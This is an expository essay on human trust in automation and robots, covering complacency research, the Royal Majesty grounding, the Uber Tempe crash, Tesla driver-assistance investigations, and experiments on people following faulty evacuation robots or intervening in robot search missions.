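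But the two figures may describe different cars. Waymo's rate covers one company's cars in five urban areas, while survey respondents may have any manufacturer's car in mind, in any weather. Many respondents may also live where no such service runs. They would then have nothing at stake and, by Lee and See's definition, would neither trust nor distrust the cars.

People can also know the crash rate and still refuse to ride in a driverless car. They may enjoy driving, object to having no driver to hold responsible, or worry mainly about fatal crashes, whose rate can't yet be judged from Waymo's short record. None of these reasons is a mistake about reliability. A survey could detect under-trust by asking how many injury crashes people expect per million miles from a named company's cars and from human drivers. Someone who expects ten from Waymo's cars is under-trusting them, but a person who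 accurately estimates 0.67 may still prefer to drive without under-trusting the cars.

Cut-off scores don't solve this problem. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) combined online surveys of 938 people about police facial recognition and biometric payments. Participants watched a short video about one of the systems, completed a trust questionnaire and chose a phrase to describe their trust. The researchers used these phrases to divide the questionnaire's five-point scale, labelling average scores of 2.30 or below as under-trust and 3.61 or above as over-trust.

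Beltrão and colleagues treated "I trust it completely" as a sign of over-trust, but they didn't measure how accurate either system was. Complete trust in a system that never made a mistake would therefore count as over-trust. If we applied the same cut-offs to driverless cars, a score of 3.7 would mean over-trust both before and after the crash rate halved. They warn that the ranges are only a first guide and need interpreting in context.

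### Objections to calibration as a goal

Benk and Sokol argue that researchers apply calibration to problems it doesn't fit. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm approaching. An AI system correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is injured. The hiker's trust matched the system's ability to find the shorter path, but it might have been better to ask whether to wait or turn back.

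They object that calibration assumes somebody can tell whether the system is correct, that the standard for judging it stays stable, and that the goals and options are already settled. They accept that calibration works for well-defined problems. Deciding how long to leave the example robot alone is mostly a well-defined problem, because anyone who looks can tell whether its track has jammed. Its failure rate changes with terrain and software, but engineers can measure it again.

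The objection is stronger when the robot's job is to find something unexpected. If it misses a kind of leak that nobody has described to it, there may be no record of the failure to compare with the operator's trust. The assumption that the options are settled can also fail. For a robot that can do serious harm within 3 minutes, working out the best time between checks distracts from the question of whether to send it in at all.

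Benk and Sokol add that trusting a system is only one way to deal with uncertainty, and that people also use fixed rules or proceed in small steps. For example, a site could lengthen the interval between checks by half an hour after each fault-free week without deciding how much to trust the robot. This may work well, but the site still needs the robot's failure rate and the cost of a fault to know when to stop.

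Another objection, from Chiou and Lee in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, is that giving people information to calibrate their trust won't be enough for them to work well with a machine in the long run. They want machines to be responsive, meaning able to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. Their working criteria include promptly telling people when the machine lacks the resources for a task and noticing when a person has missed a signal.

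This seems right for a robot that works alongside people, but one without a radio link can't respond to its operator until somebody checks on it. Chiou and Lee report that no instrument for measuring responsivity exists yet, although they are developing one. Part of the idea already fits the comparison in hours. If the example robot's requests for help get through, the best time for the next check depends on when the last request came. A more responsive robot therefore changes the interval the operator should accept, and we can still measure whether the operator accepts it.

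Ding and colleagues raise a narrower objection based on their own results. A gap between two scores doesn't show which side is responsible for it, so they want future systems to keep the evidence behind each score. For the inspection robot, separate estimates of the failure rate, the cost of a check and the loss from a fault would preserve that evidence and help staff decide what to change. If an operator over-trusts a robot that has developed a loose cable, either persuading the operator to check more often or replacing the cable would narrow the gap.

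## Supervisors who watch too seldom

An operator can over-trust a robot for months without any harm, because the mistake matters only when the robot fails and nobody is checking. Psychologists call this problem complacency, and since the early 1990s they have staged such failures in simulators to find out when people miss them.

### Missed failures in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a desktop flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants had to steer, manage fuel, and step in when the automation missed an engine malfunction, the same kinds of task as in Bagheri and Jamieson's model. For some people the automation corrected 88% of malfunctions throughout, and for others only a little over half. For the rest, it switched between the two levels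 every ten minutes.

People whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose automation kept switching between levels of reliability detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to monitor the engine caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied.

People monitored the switching automation better, but it also left them more failures to catch than the 88% automation did. If people caught 33% of the automation's failures at both constant levels, about 8% of all malfunctions got past both the person and the automation when the automation corrected 88%, and about 30% did when it corrected just over half. With the switching automation, which corrected about 70% on average, about 5% got past both. A site would therefore gain little by making a good robot less reliable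 to keep its operator alert.

Failures in this experiment came every few minutes, far more often than most robots' serious faults. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman had the automation fail just once in a 30-minute session. About half the participants who had several tasks noticed the failure, and they were less likely to notice it if it came late in the session. Most of those who only had to monitor the engine noticed it.

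This is closer to the inspection robot's jammed track, except that the track stays jammed, so an operator who misses it at one check can find it at the next. The laboratory results apply more directly to brief failures, such as a patrol robot driving past a leak without reporting it.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Professionals also miss automation failures. Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted when two aircraft would come too close. The aid helped when it worked, but when it missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to detect it than they were without the aid. Eye tracking linked the misses to fewer looks at the radar display.

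In 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight information such as speed and altitude much more than at the display that shows what the autopilot is doing. They often failed to notice when the autopilot changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at the new mode without working out how it would affect the aircraft.

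Not every experiment has found a problem. In a simulated air traffic control task in the late 1980s, people monitored for conflicts with a computer aid that occasionally failed. They detected the conflicts it missed about as well as people without an aid did. The participants had no other task, which fits the result from the engine task. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects both novices and experts, and that practice alone doesn't remove it.

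### Attention or trust?

On this account, people miss failures because their attention is elsewhere. When participants neglect the steering, they immediately see the aircraft drift off target. They get no such feedback when they neglect a gauge, particularly when nobody tells them what they missed. They therefore learn to give the manual tasks more attention, which can happen without their deciding that the automation is trustworthy.

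Monitoring depends on attention as well as on where people look. In 1997, Indramani Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the engine gauges to the centre of the screen, and people still missed failures. They could have had the gauges in view while thinking about something else, like the pilots who looked at a new mode without understanding it. An operator's log of camera checks could fail to show the same kind of lapse, since it records that a picture was on the screen, not whether anyone examined it.

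The evidence is weak that people miss failures because they trust the automation too much. Participants whose automation missed nearly half the malfunctions monitored it badly, even though they had plenty of reason to distrust it. People with only one task monitored well even when their automation was highly reliable. Studies that compare trust ratings with missed failures can't show whether trust is the cause, because reliable automation may separately raise trust and make people look less often. A better test would change people's trust while keeping the automation's reliability and their workload the same.

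Inattentive monitors may also be under strain. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car, people watching for hazards detected fewer of them as time went on, and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress. An operator who starts missing faults after half an hour may be tired from watching, and persuading them to trust the robot less wouldn't relieve that tiredness.

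### Is complacency an explanation?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that complacency is a folk model, an everyday idea that seems to explain behaviour but only renames it. An investigator sees that an operator missed a warning, concludes that the operator was complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason for missing the warning. No evidence about the operator could prove this explanation wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel also objected that researchers define complacency using other vague terms, such as overconfidence, and apply it to ever more situations.

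Some definitions deserve this criticism. A 2002 NASA report defined complacency as a kind of self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant, but missing a gauge isn't evidence of self-satisfaction.

Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 to the broader charge that ideas such as trust and workload are folk models. They argued that researchers can measure trust and workload separately from the errors they are supposed to explain, and can make predictions that might fail. The engine experiments tested such a prediction about complacency, that people would miss more failures when they had other tasks. It would have been wrong if people with only one task had missed just as many.

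This reply works better for groups in experiments than for one person after an accident. The researchers changed the number of tasks and kept the automation the same, so we can say that having several tasks makes people miss more failures. An investigator can't rerun the accident with less work for the operator.

Moray raised a different objection, described earlier. He accepted that people can check too seldom, but not that missing a failure proves they did. In 2003 he used "complacent" for people who check less than they should, "sceptical" for those who check more, and "eutactic" for those who check as often as they should. By this standard, the 33% detection rate alone doesn't show complacency.

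Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey offered another standard in 2008. Their participants ran a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers worked out which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis, then counted how many each participant looked up. Participants looked up too few, and those who accepted a wrong diagnosis were among the least thorough. This standard measures checking directly, whether or not anything goes wrong. Moray could still reply that a full check isn't always worth the time if the aid is nearly always right.

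Even a measured shortfall in checking doesn't tell us why it occurred, and the same caution applies when accident reports use the word.

### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, mentioned earlier as an example of misuse, left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. At about 12:52, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates as if they were satellite positions. At 22:25 the next day the ship, with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it was.

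The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), states that the crew failed to notice the problem for more than 34 hours, although the clock times in the report give about 33 and a half. Both figures are well above the 24 hours that Lee and See mention.

During that time the officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the faulty GPS unit. The plots therefore agreed with the electronic map, which used the same data. More than thirty of these checks, made at the proper interval, could not have revealed the fault unless an officer also noticed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on the unit's small screen, which meant that it was no longer using satellites. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they hadn't seen them.

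The officers could have compared the GPS with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system on board. The chief officer said he did this at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found a difference of about a mile. That is hard to believe, because the two positions should have been about 14 miles apart by then if the ship had drifted at a steady rate. The NTSB concluded that the officers weren't making deliberate comparisons.

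The equipment gave them little warning. The GPS unit's alarm lasted one second and sounded in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer hadn't connected a louder external one. Another alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate, but after the cable failed, both positions came from the same speed and heading data, so they matched. The crew had also left the depth alarm at its harbour setting, which made it useless. At the usual setting, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

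The bridge crew had other evidence in the last hours. The chief officer identified a radar target as the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes without seeing it, because the target was where the map showed the buoy. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck 17 miles away. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He also did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead.

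The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB suggests that the officers may have thought a second source unnecessary. We can roughly test whether that was reasonable. If the ship had sailed continuously since it entered service, comparing GPS with Loran-C for one minute every hour would have taken about 500 hours. The grounding cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue, or $14,000 for each of those hours. Even if such a failure happened only once in 35 years, the comparison would have been well worth making. Because the ship drifted only about half a mile an hour, one comparison per four-hour watch would probably have been enough.

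The officers checked too little by Moray's standard or, more precisely, they checked the wrong thing. The NTSB named their overreliance on the automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, the system's design and the second officer's failure to respond.

### The safety operator in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The company paid an operator to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over when necessary. The NTSB found that the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip and had spent nearly a third of it looking down towards the phone.

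The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back emergency braking for a second, partly to avoid braking for false alarms, and not to brake hard if the crash was already unavoidable. In that case it relied on the operator to brake hard. The operator had looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and begin to stop.

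In the few critical seconds when the operator looked down, the car travelled nearly 100 metres unsupervised. Earlier in the trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without consequences.

Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times with the automation on. Even if none of her trips had included an emergency, she could have concluded from the rule of three only that emergencies occurred on fewer than about 4% of trips. That was not enough to justify watching television, but each uneventful trip would have felt like evidence that looking away was safe.

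The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but that doesn't establish what she believed about the car. She may have trusted it, been bored, or not thought about the risk at all. The case also differs from the engine experiments, in which the researchers imposed the competing tasks. Uber had left her little to do besides monitor, and she brought the competing task herself.

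About five months before the crash, Uber began testing with one operator per car instead of two, which removed a colleague who might have objected to the operator's phone use. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the braking system's radar could interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The NTSB concluded that the operator's failure to monitor the driving was the probable cause, and that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash.

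When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift.

### Investigations of driver assistance

Many private cars now require the same kind of supervision from drivers who have not been trained as test operators. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road all the time. The NTSB listed driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of two crashes involving such systems, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

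The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looked at drivers' attention in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it closed in 2024. In 59 of the crashes it examined, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls meant to keep drivers attentive.

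NHTSA's later investigations of FSD concern how the car behaves and whether it warns the driver in time. In October 2024, the agency opened an investigation into four crashes in poor visibility. A second, opened in October 2025, covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025).

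In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the visibility investigation to an engineering analysis, a step that can lead to a recall. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that the analysis covers 3.2 million cars and nine crashes in which the software didn't quickly alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor conditions. Tesla told the regulator that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com, adds that in some incidents FSD either lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

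A driver who waits for the car's warning before paying attention makes the same mistake as the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, who used a backup alarm as their main check. The nine crashes don't show how many drivers did this. Some may have been watching the road, but in fog they might not have seen the hazard much sooner than the cameras detected it.

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver was reportedly using driver assistance, and NHTSA opened a special crash investigation. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports nearly 50 such investigations involving Teslas since 2016. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three further fatal crashes in which federal records list Autopilot or FSD as engaged.

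A record that a system was engaged doesn't prove that the system caused the crash or that the driver had stopped watching. The public often can't find out more. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

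### The hours without a crash

Even complete crash reports would make drivers seem less attentive than they are, because a mistake that the driver corrects causes no crash. Suppose drivers watch the road 95% of the time and correct 99% of the car's dangerous mistakes while watching, but none while looking away. Out of 1,000 such mistakes, 50 would cause a crash while the driver is looking away and about 10 would cause a crash while the driver is watching. Investigators would find an inattentive driver in about 84% of crashes, even though drivers were inattentive only 5% of the time.

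Researchers also can't calculate a failure rate from crash reports without knowing the distance driven. Nine crashes in fog and glare would be a rate a hundred times higher if FSD had driven a million miles in such conditions than if it had driven a hundred million. To learn how people normally supervise their cars, researchers have to record the uneventful hours as well.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied small groups of drivers in a month-long trial published in 2021. People using Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed, were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the trial as at the start.

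A 2024 study by the institute followed 14 people new to Autopilot who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles with the system on and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, about one every three miles. They usually responded within seconds, often by nudging the wheel. But the longer they used the system, the sooner they turned their attention away after a reminder stopped.

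About half the reminders came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the car to detect. So a driver could get a reminder while watching the road, or stop one by nudging the wheel without looking up.

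## People who follow a faulty robot in an emergency

An operator who leaves a robot alone can consult its fault record, check on it later and take over if it gets stuck. Someone following a robot out of a burning building has no record to consult, has only seconds to decide whether to obey one instruction, and could die if they choose wrongly. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, add that an evacuee can't affect what the robot does and can only choose between its directions and their own intuition.

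Someone following a robot in an emergency has to judge whether its route is more likely to be safe than the best alternative they can see. Knowing the best interval between checks doesn't help them do that. A robot that is right only 70% of the time is worth following if the only other corridor is probably on fire, but an open door to the street is a better choice than following a robot that is right 95% of the time.

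### The Georgia Tech experiment

Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li, Robert Allen, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner of Georgia Tech used a real robot and artificial smoke to test whether people would follow one in an emergency. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier.

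A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. It first led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before getting there, according to the press release quoted in Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016). The volunteers, mostly college students, then closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. They didn't know an emergency was coming. But the researchers had told them that the experiment also tested how well the robot could guide people to a room, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports.

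Meanwhile, the researchers filled the corridor outside with smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot again, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. It was pointing away from the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

The figure of 26 may leave out two people who didn't follow the robot. The technology news site Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people took part, the researchers dropped two for unrelated reasons, and another two stayed in the room. Excluding the two who stayed is defensible because they never had to choose between the robot and the exit signs. If we count them, 26 of 28 followed.

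Thirteen people is a small group, but enough to show that most people would still follow this robot after one bad journey. If half of all people would refuse, the chance of 13 in a row following it would be about 1 in 8,000. We can't rule out that up to a fifth would refuse.

The team also ran smaller follow-up studies with worse robots. For several participants, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In another version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit during the emergency, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. That majority includes anyone who stood waiting beside the robot, so it doesn't show that most people walked into the dark room.

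Robinette told R&D World that of the 42 participants in all versions, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left through the marked exit. The main experiment had 26 of these participants, all of whom followed the robot, so of the 16 people in the follow-ups, 11 followed it, two waited and three left. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, give a slightly different count, in which only two people left by themselves. With either count, 16 people are too few to show which kind of failure most discourages people from following a robot.

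### Mistakes in simulated evacuations

The team had expected people to abandon the robot, because participants in their computer simulations often had. In Robinette, Howard and Wagner's study, people recruited online went through two virtual mazes and chose before each one whether to use a robot guide. A good robot found the exit within 30 seconds, a roundabout one took 90 seconds, and a third drove to a corner with no exit and stopped. Participants reported 53% less trust after poor guidance.

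People were more likely to give up a robot that had guided them poorly when they had more to lose. In one version of the experiment, they earned a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly, and poor guidance reduced the number who chose the robot again by 30%. In another, they imagined an emergency that they would survive only by getting out in time, and poor guidance reduced the number by 50%. Wagner and colleagues found that some people in the bonus version no longer trusted the robot but kept using it because they thought a bad guide was better than none.

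These figures apply to failures that people could easily recognize. In pilot studies, Robinette and colleagues tested a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. The researchers dropped that failure, along with others that people were slow to notice. A robot leading people to a blocked exit in a real fire might also give no sign of its mistake until they arrived.

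A later simulation was much closer to the Georgia Tech experiment. The robot took a roundabout route to a meeting room in a virtual office, and when an emergency followed, it returned and offered to lead people out. Its earlier mistake again greatly reduced the number of people who followed. The kind of mistake therefore can't explain why people behaved differently in the real-world Georgia Tech experiment.

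One likely reason is that the simulations asked people whether they wanted a guide, which reminded them that they could refuse, while the real robot just pointed. The robot's physical presence may also have mattered. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and others in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction by video from another room.

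Stress is another possible explanation. Wagner and colleagues suggest that people in an emergency may focus on the most obvious route and ignore the rest. But when the researchers presented the virtual maze as an emergency, people became more sensitive to the robot's mistakes. Stress can therefore explain what happened in the corridor only if real smoke and alarms affect people differently from an imagined threat.

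Whether people follow a robot probably also depends on the alternatives they can see. Nayyar and Wagner (2019), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, put 480 people through a simulated office evacuation with a 40-second time limit. For half of them, the robot had earlier driven in a figure of eight on the way to a meeting room. In some versions one robot led the person out, while in others a series of stationary robots pointed the way. Half the participants saw a crowd running in the opposite direction. The table shows how many of the roughly 60 people in each group followed the robots.

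| Guidance | Crowd running the other way | Followed, no earlier mistake | Followed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot leads | No | 75% | 60% |
| One robot leads | Yes | 45% | 12% |
| Stationary robots point | No | 27% | 19% |
| Stationary robots point | Yes | 2% | 3% |

Without a crowd, the share of people who followed the robot was 15 percentage points lower when it had made a mistake, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. With a crowd, the gap was 33 points, which is far too large to be chance. People seem to be put off by a robot's mistake mainly when they have something else to follow. Participants in the Georgia Tech corridor had no crowd, and many of them hadn't noticed the exit sign.

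### A second evacuation with a real robot

Wagner later moved to Pennsylvania State University, where his group staged another physical evacuation. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes how a wheeled robot led 14 people, one at a time, to a room to read a paper. Four minutes after each person sat down, an experimenter set off the smoke alarms without warning. The robot gestured towards the door and then led the way to an unfamiliar exit further away than the entrance. Twelve of the 14 people followed it.

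The procedure used alarms but no artificial smoke, so people seem willing to follow a robot away from a familiar entrance even when no smoke blocks it. This is notable because people in emergencies sometimes ignore nearby exits in favour of the entrance they know, according to GTRI, Georgia Tech's research institute. But the sample is small, and the true share of followers could be anywhere from 57% to 98%. The robot also made no planned mistake, so the result applies to following robots in general and not to following faulty ones.

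The 14 were part of a larger study with 114 participants. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023), written when nearly 70 had taken part, says the study compared one robot that led people with a series of robots that pointed the way, for both individuals and groups. Nayyar and Wagner also planned versions in which the robot changed its directions midway or actors ignored it. The version with actors could show whether other people's behavior outweighs a real robot's guidance as easily as it did a simulated robot's.

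### Did people trust the robot too much?

In the main Georgia Tech experiment, the robot pointed to a real exit during the emergency, so its instruction was correct. People may still have trusted it too much, because those who had seen it get lost had good reason to doubt it. How much they should have doubted it depends on what they believed beforehand.

Suppose one person assumes that a building's emergency robot must have been tested, and is as confident in it as if they had seen it succeed on 19 of 20 trips. One bad trip lowers their estimate of its success rate from 95% to about 90%. A second person starts with no idea how good the robot is, and the same trip lowers their estimate from 50% to 33%. If both think the smoky way back has a 60% chance of being safe, the first should follow the robot and the second should turn round. The first person's confidence was misplaced, since this was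 an experimental robot with somebody steering it, but they couldn't have known that.

Several readers of the Schneier on Security post similarly argued that the label made the robot look official, and one guessed that a flashing sign saying "this way" would have worked as well. The researchers' own explanation, that the robot may have become an authority figure, is similar. Another reader suggested that people who saw an experimenter deal with the broken robot might have assumed it had since been repaired. All 42 participants met a robot, so the experiment can't separate trust in the robot from trust in the people who put it there.

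Some participants may not have felt at risk. Several told the researchers that they regarded the danger as part of the experiment, while others saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. Someone with nothing at stake isn't trusting the robot by Lee and See's definition. Wagner and colleagues reply that people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic. Disbelief therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result, but people who found the emergency realistic could have followed to get out, and the rest to finish the study.

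The smoke was also in the corridor that led back to the entrance, and people learn to stay out of smoke. This weakens the dark-room result in particular, because someone avoiding the smoke would have stayed away from the entrance even if they thought the robot was useless.

Wagner and colleagues take most seriously the possibility that participants followed the robot because they saw no alternative. Most remembered the robot's earlier mistake, but many hadn't noticed the exit sign and had looked almost entirely at the robot. Under the researchers' own theory, a situation calls for trust only if the person could choose an option that doesn't depend on the robot, so they accept that it is debatable whether trust was involved. Although 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, the researchers think these people inferred their trust afterwards from what they had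 done.

People can also comply with a robot they suspect is dangerous. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot outside a locked student dormitory asked passers-by to let it in. Of the 15 people who thought the robot might be a bomb threat, 13 let it in.

The Georgia Tech experiment is therefore good evidence that people rely on robots, but not that they trust them. The abstract of Wagner's 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (University of Notre Dame), still concludes from simulations, virtual reality and physical experiments that people tend to over-trust robots. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites over-trust as one reason to design robots that keep out of evacuees' way instead of guiding them. That may be sensible whether or not people trust robots, because following a broken one into a dead end is equally dangerous in both cases.

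### What a stronger test would need

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on whether people follow a faulty robot in an emergency. A robot shows participants round virtual university buildings, tells them that they may use any exit, and has them lead it out of one building. In the next building, it makes two obvious navigation errors. A fire or a gunman then appears, and the robot leads them away from clearly marked exits. Eye tracking shows whether participants looked at the exit signs, so the researchers can distinguish people who ignored an exit from people who never saw it. The researchers predicted that participants would tend to follow the robot despite its errors.

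Researchers would need more comparison groups to separate trust in the robot from trust in its surroundings. One group would have the robot, one a human guide who had made the same mistakes, one a lit sign and one no guide. If 95% of one group and 75% of another took the suggested exit, researchers would need about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would take about 200 people, compared with 114 in the whole Pennsylvania State study.

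It would also help to ask participants before the alarm how likely the robot would be to find a safe exit, so their answers couldn't be attempts to justify what they did later. The question might make them suspect an emergency, though, so the researchers would have to hide it among other questions or ask a separate group who had seen the robot make the same mistakes.

Making the danger convincing is harder. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues point out that participants know they are in an experiment, and that a simulated emergency realistic enough to make them forget this could injure someone who panics.

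## Operators who step in too soon

An operator who trusts a robot too little takes over work that it would have finished by itself. This mistake is harder to detect than complacency because an unnecessary takeover looks the same as a necessary one, whereas a missed failure leaves a jammed robot. If the inspection robot's operator takes over at every staircase, nobody learns how many the robot would have climbed.

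Under-trust can last longer than over-trust. An operator who leaves an unreliable robot alone will eventually find it stuck and can learn from that, but one who always takes over on stairs never sees how well the robot climbs them. To find out whether people step in too soon, researchers have to let the robot continue without help and compare the results.

### Search missions with and without an operator

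In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) made this comparison with real robots at a CSIRO test site in Brisbane. They adapted the missions from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge and used the system of CSIRO's team, which had tied for the top score in the final. Three or four tracked and legged robots searched a course of tunnels, ramps and narrow passages for 16 items, including ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor.

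In six half-hour missions, an operator could redirect or steer the robots at any time. In another six, the operator sent the robots off and then only checked the pictures they sent back of possible items. Four earlier cave runs bring the total to 16 missions, but all four had an operator, so they can't be used for comparison.

| Measure | With an operator | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Items found, out of 96 | 90 | 79 |
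| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance driven | 9.5 km | 8.3 km |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator looked at a picture | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from looking to reporting the item | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

Robinson and colleagues credit the robots alone with 81 items, but their mission records show that two of those came after the half hour ended.

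The teams with an operator found 11 more items than the robots alone, and seven of these came from one pair of missions. In that pair, a chair had narrowed a passage, and the robots alone found only seven of the 16 items, while the team with an operator found 14. Three of the other five pairs were ties. The three untied pairs all favoured the teams with an operator, but if having an operator made no difference, all three would still favour the same side a quarter of the time.

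We can learn even less from the safety events, which were mostly emergency stops by staff who followed the robots on foot. The paper reports one event per 563 minutes of robot time with an operator and one per 371 minutes without, but these figures seem to come from dividing the robot time of all 12 missions by each group's events. Using each group's own running time gives one event per about 280 minutes with an operator and 180 without. In any case, there were only two events with an operator and three without, which is as even as a split of five can be, so they are no evidence that either arrangement was safer.

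Operators who were also directing robots took longer to deal with the pictures. In the first mission, a robot photographed the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the picture for another ten minutes. Every team found the mannequin. On average, robots with an operator directing them photographed it 54 seconds sooner than robots working alone, but those operators looked at the picture 17 seconds later in the mission than operators who weren't directing robots.

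Directing robots may not be the only cause of this delay. Every operator directed the robots in the first mission and watched them search the same course in the second, so they had already seen the items by then. They also had less to do in the second mission, because the rules didn't let them correct a robot's mistakes about what or where an item was. Nobody had asked them to review pictures as fast as possible, either.

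### What the operators said

Two men ran all 12 missions, and each had done about 100 runs before. After watching the robots work alone, one called them "more capable than I gave them credit for" and said he might rely on the autonomy more. He also thought they were probably less efficient than when he could step in. An operator recalled an earlier cave run when the team lost confidence in the autonomy and took over, causing robots to roll over and damaging hardware.

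Leaving a robot alone can also be a mistake. In one mission without operator control, a legged robot walked into long grass and fell. The operator said he would have moved it away, which might have prevented the fall.

We can't tell from the mission scores whether these operators stepped in too often, because they only compare having an operator with having none. Suppose an operator steps in 20 times, gains six items from five of those interventions and loses two through the other 15. The team still finds four more items than the robots would have alone, but the operator should have stepped in only five times. To detect this, researchers would need to compare operators who wait different lengths of time before stepping in.

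The scores are also weak evidence about manual takeovers, which were rare. For about 70% of the mission time, the robots drove themselves while following the operator's choice of tasks or areas to search. Operators used the joystick for only about two minutes per mission. The gains could therefore have come almost entirely from operators telling the robots where to look, which they could do without doubting the robots' ability to get there.

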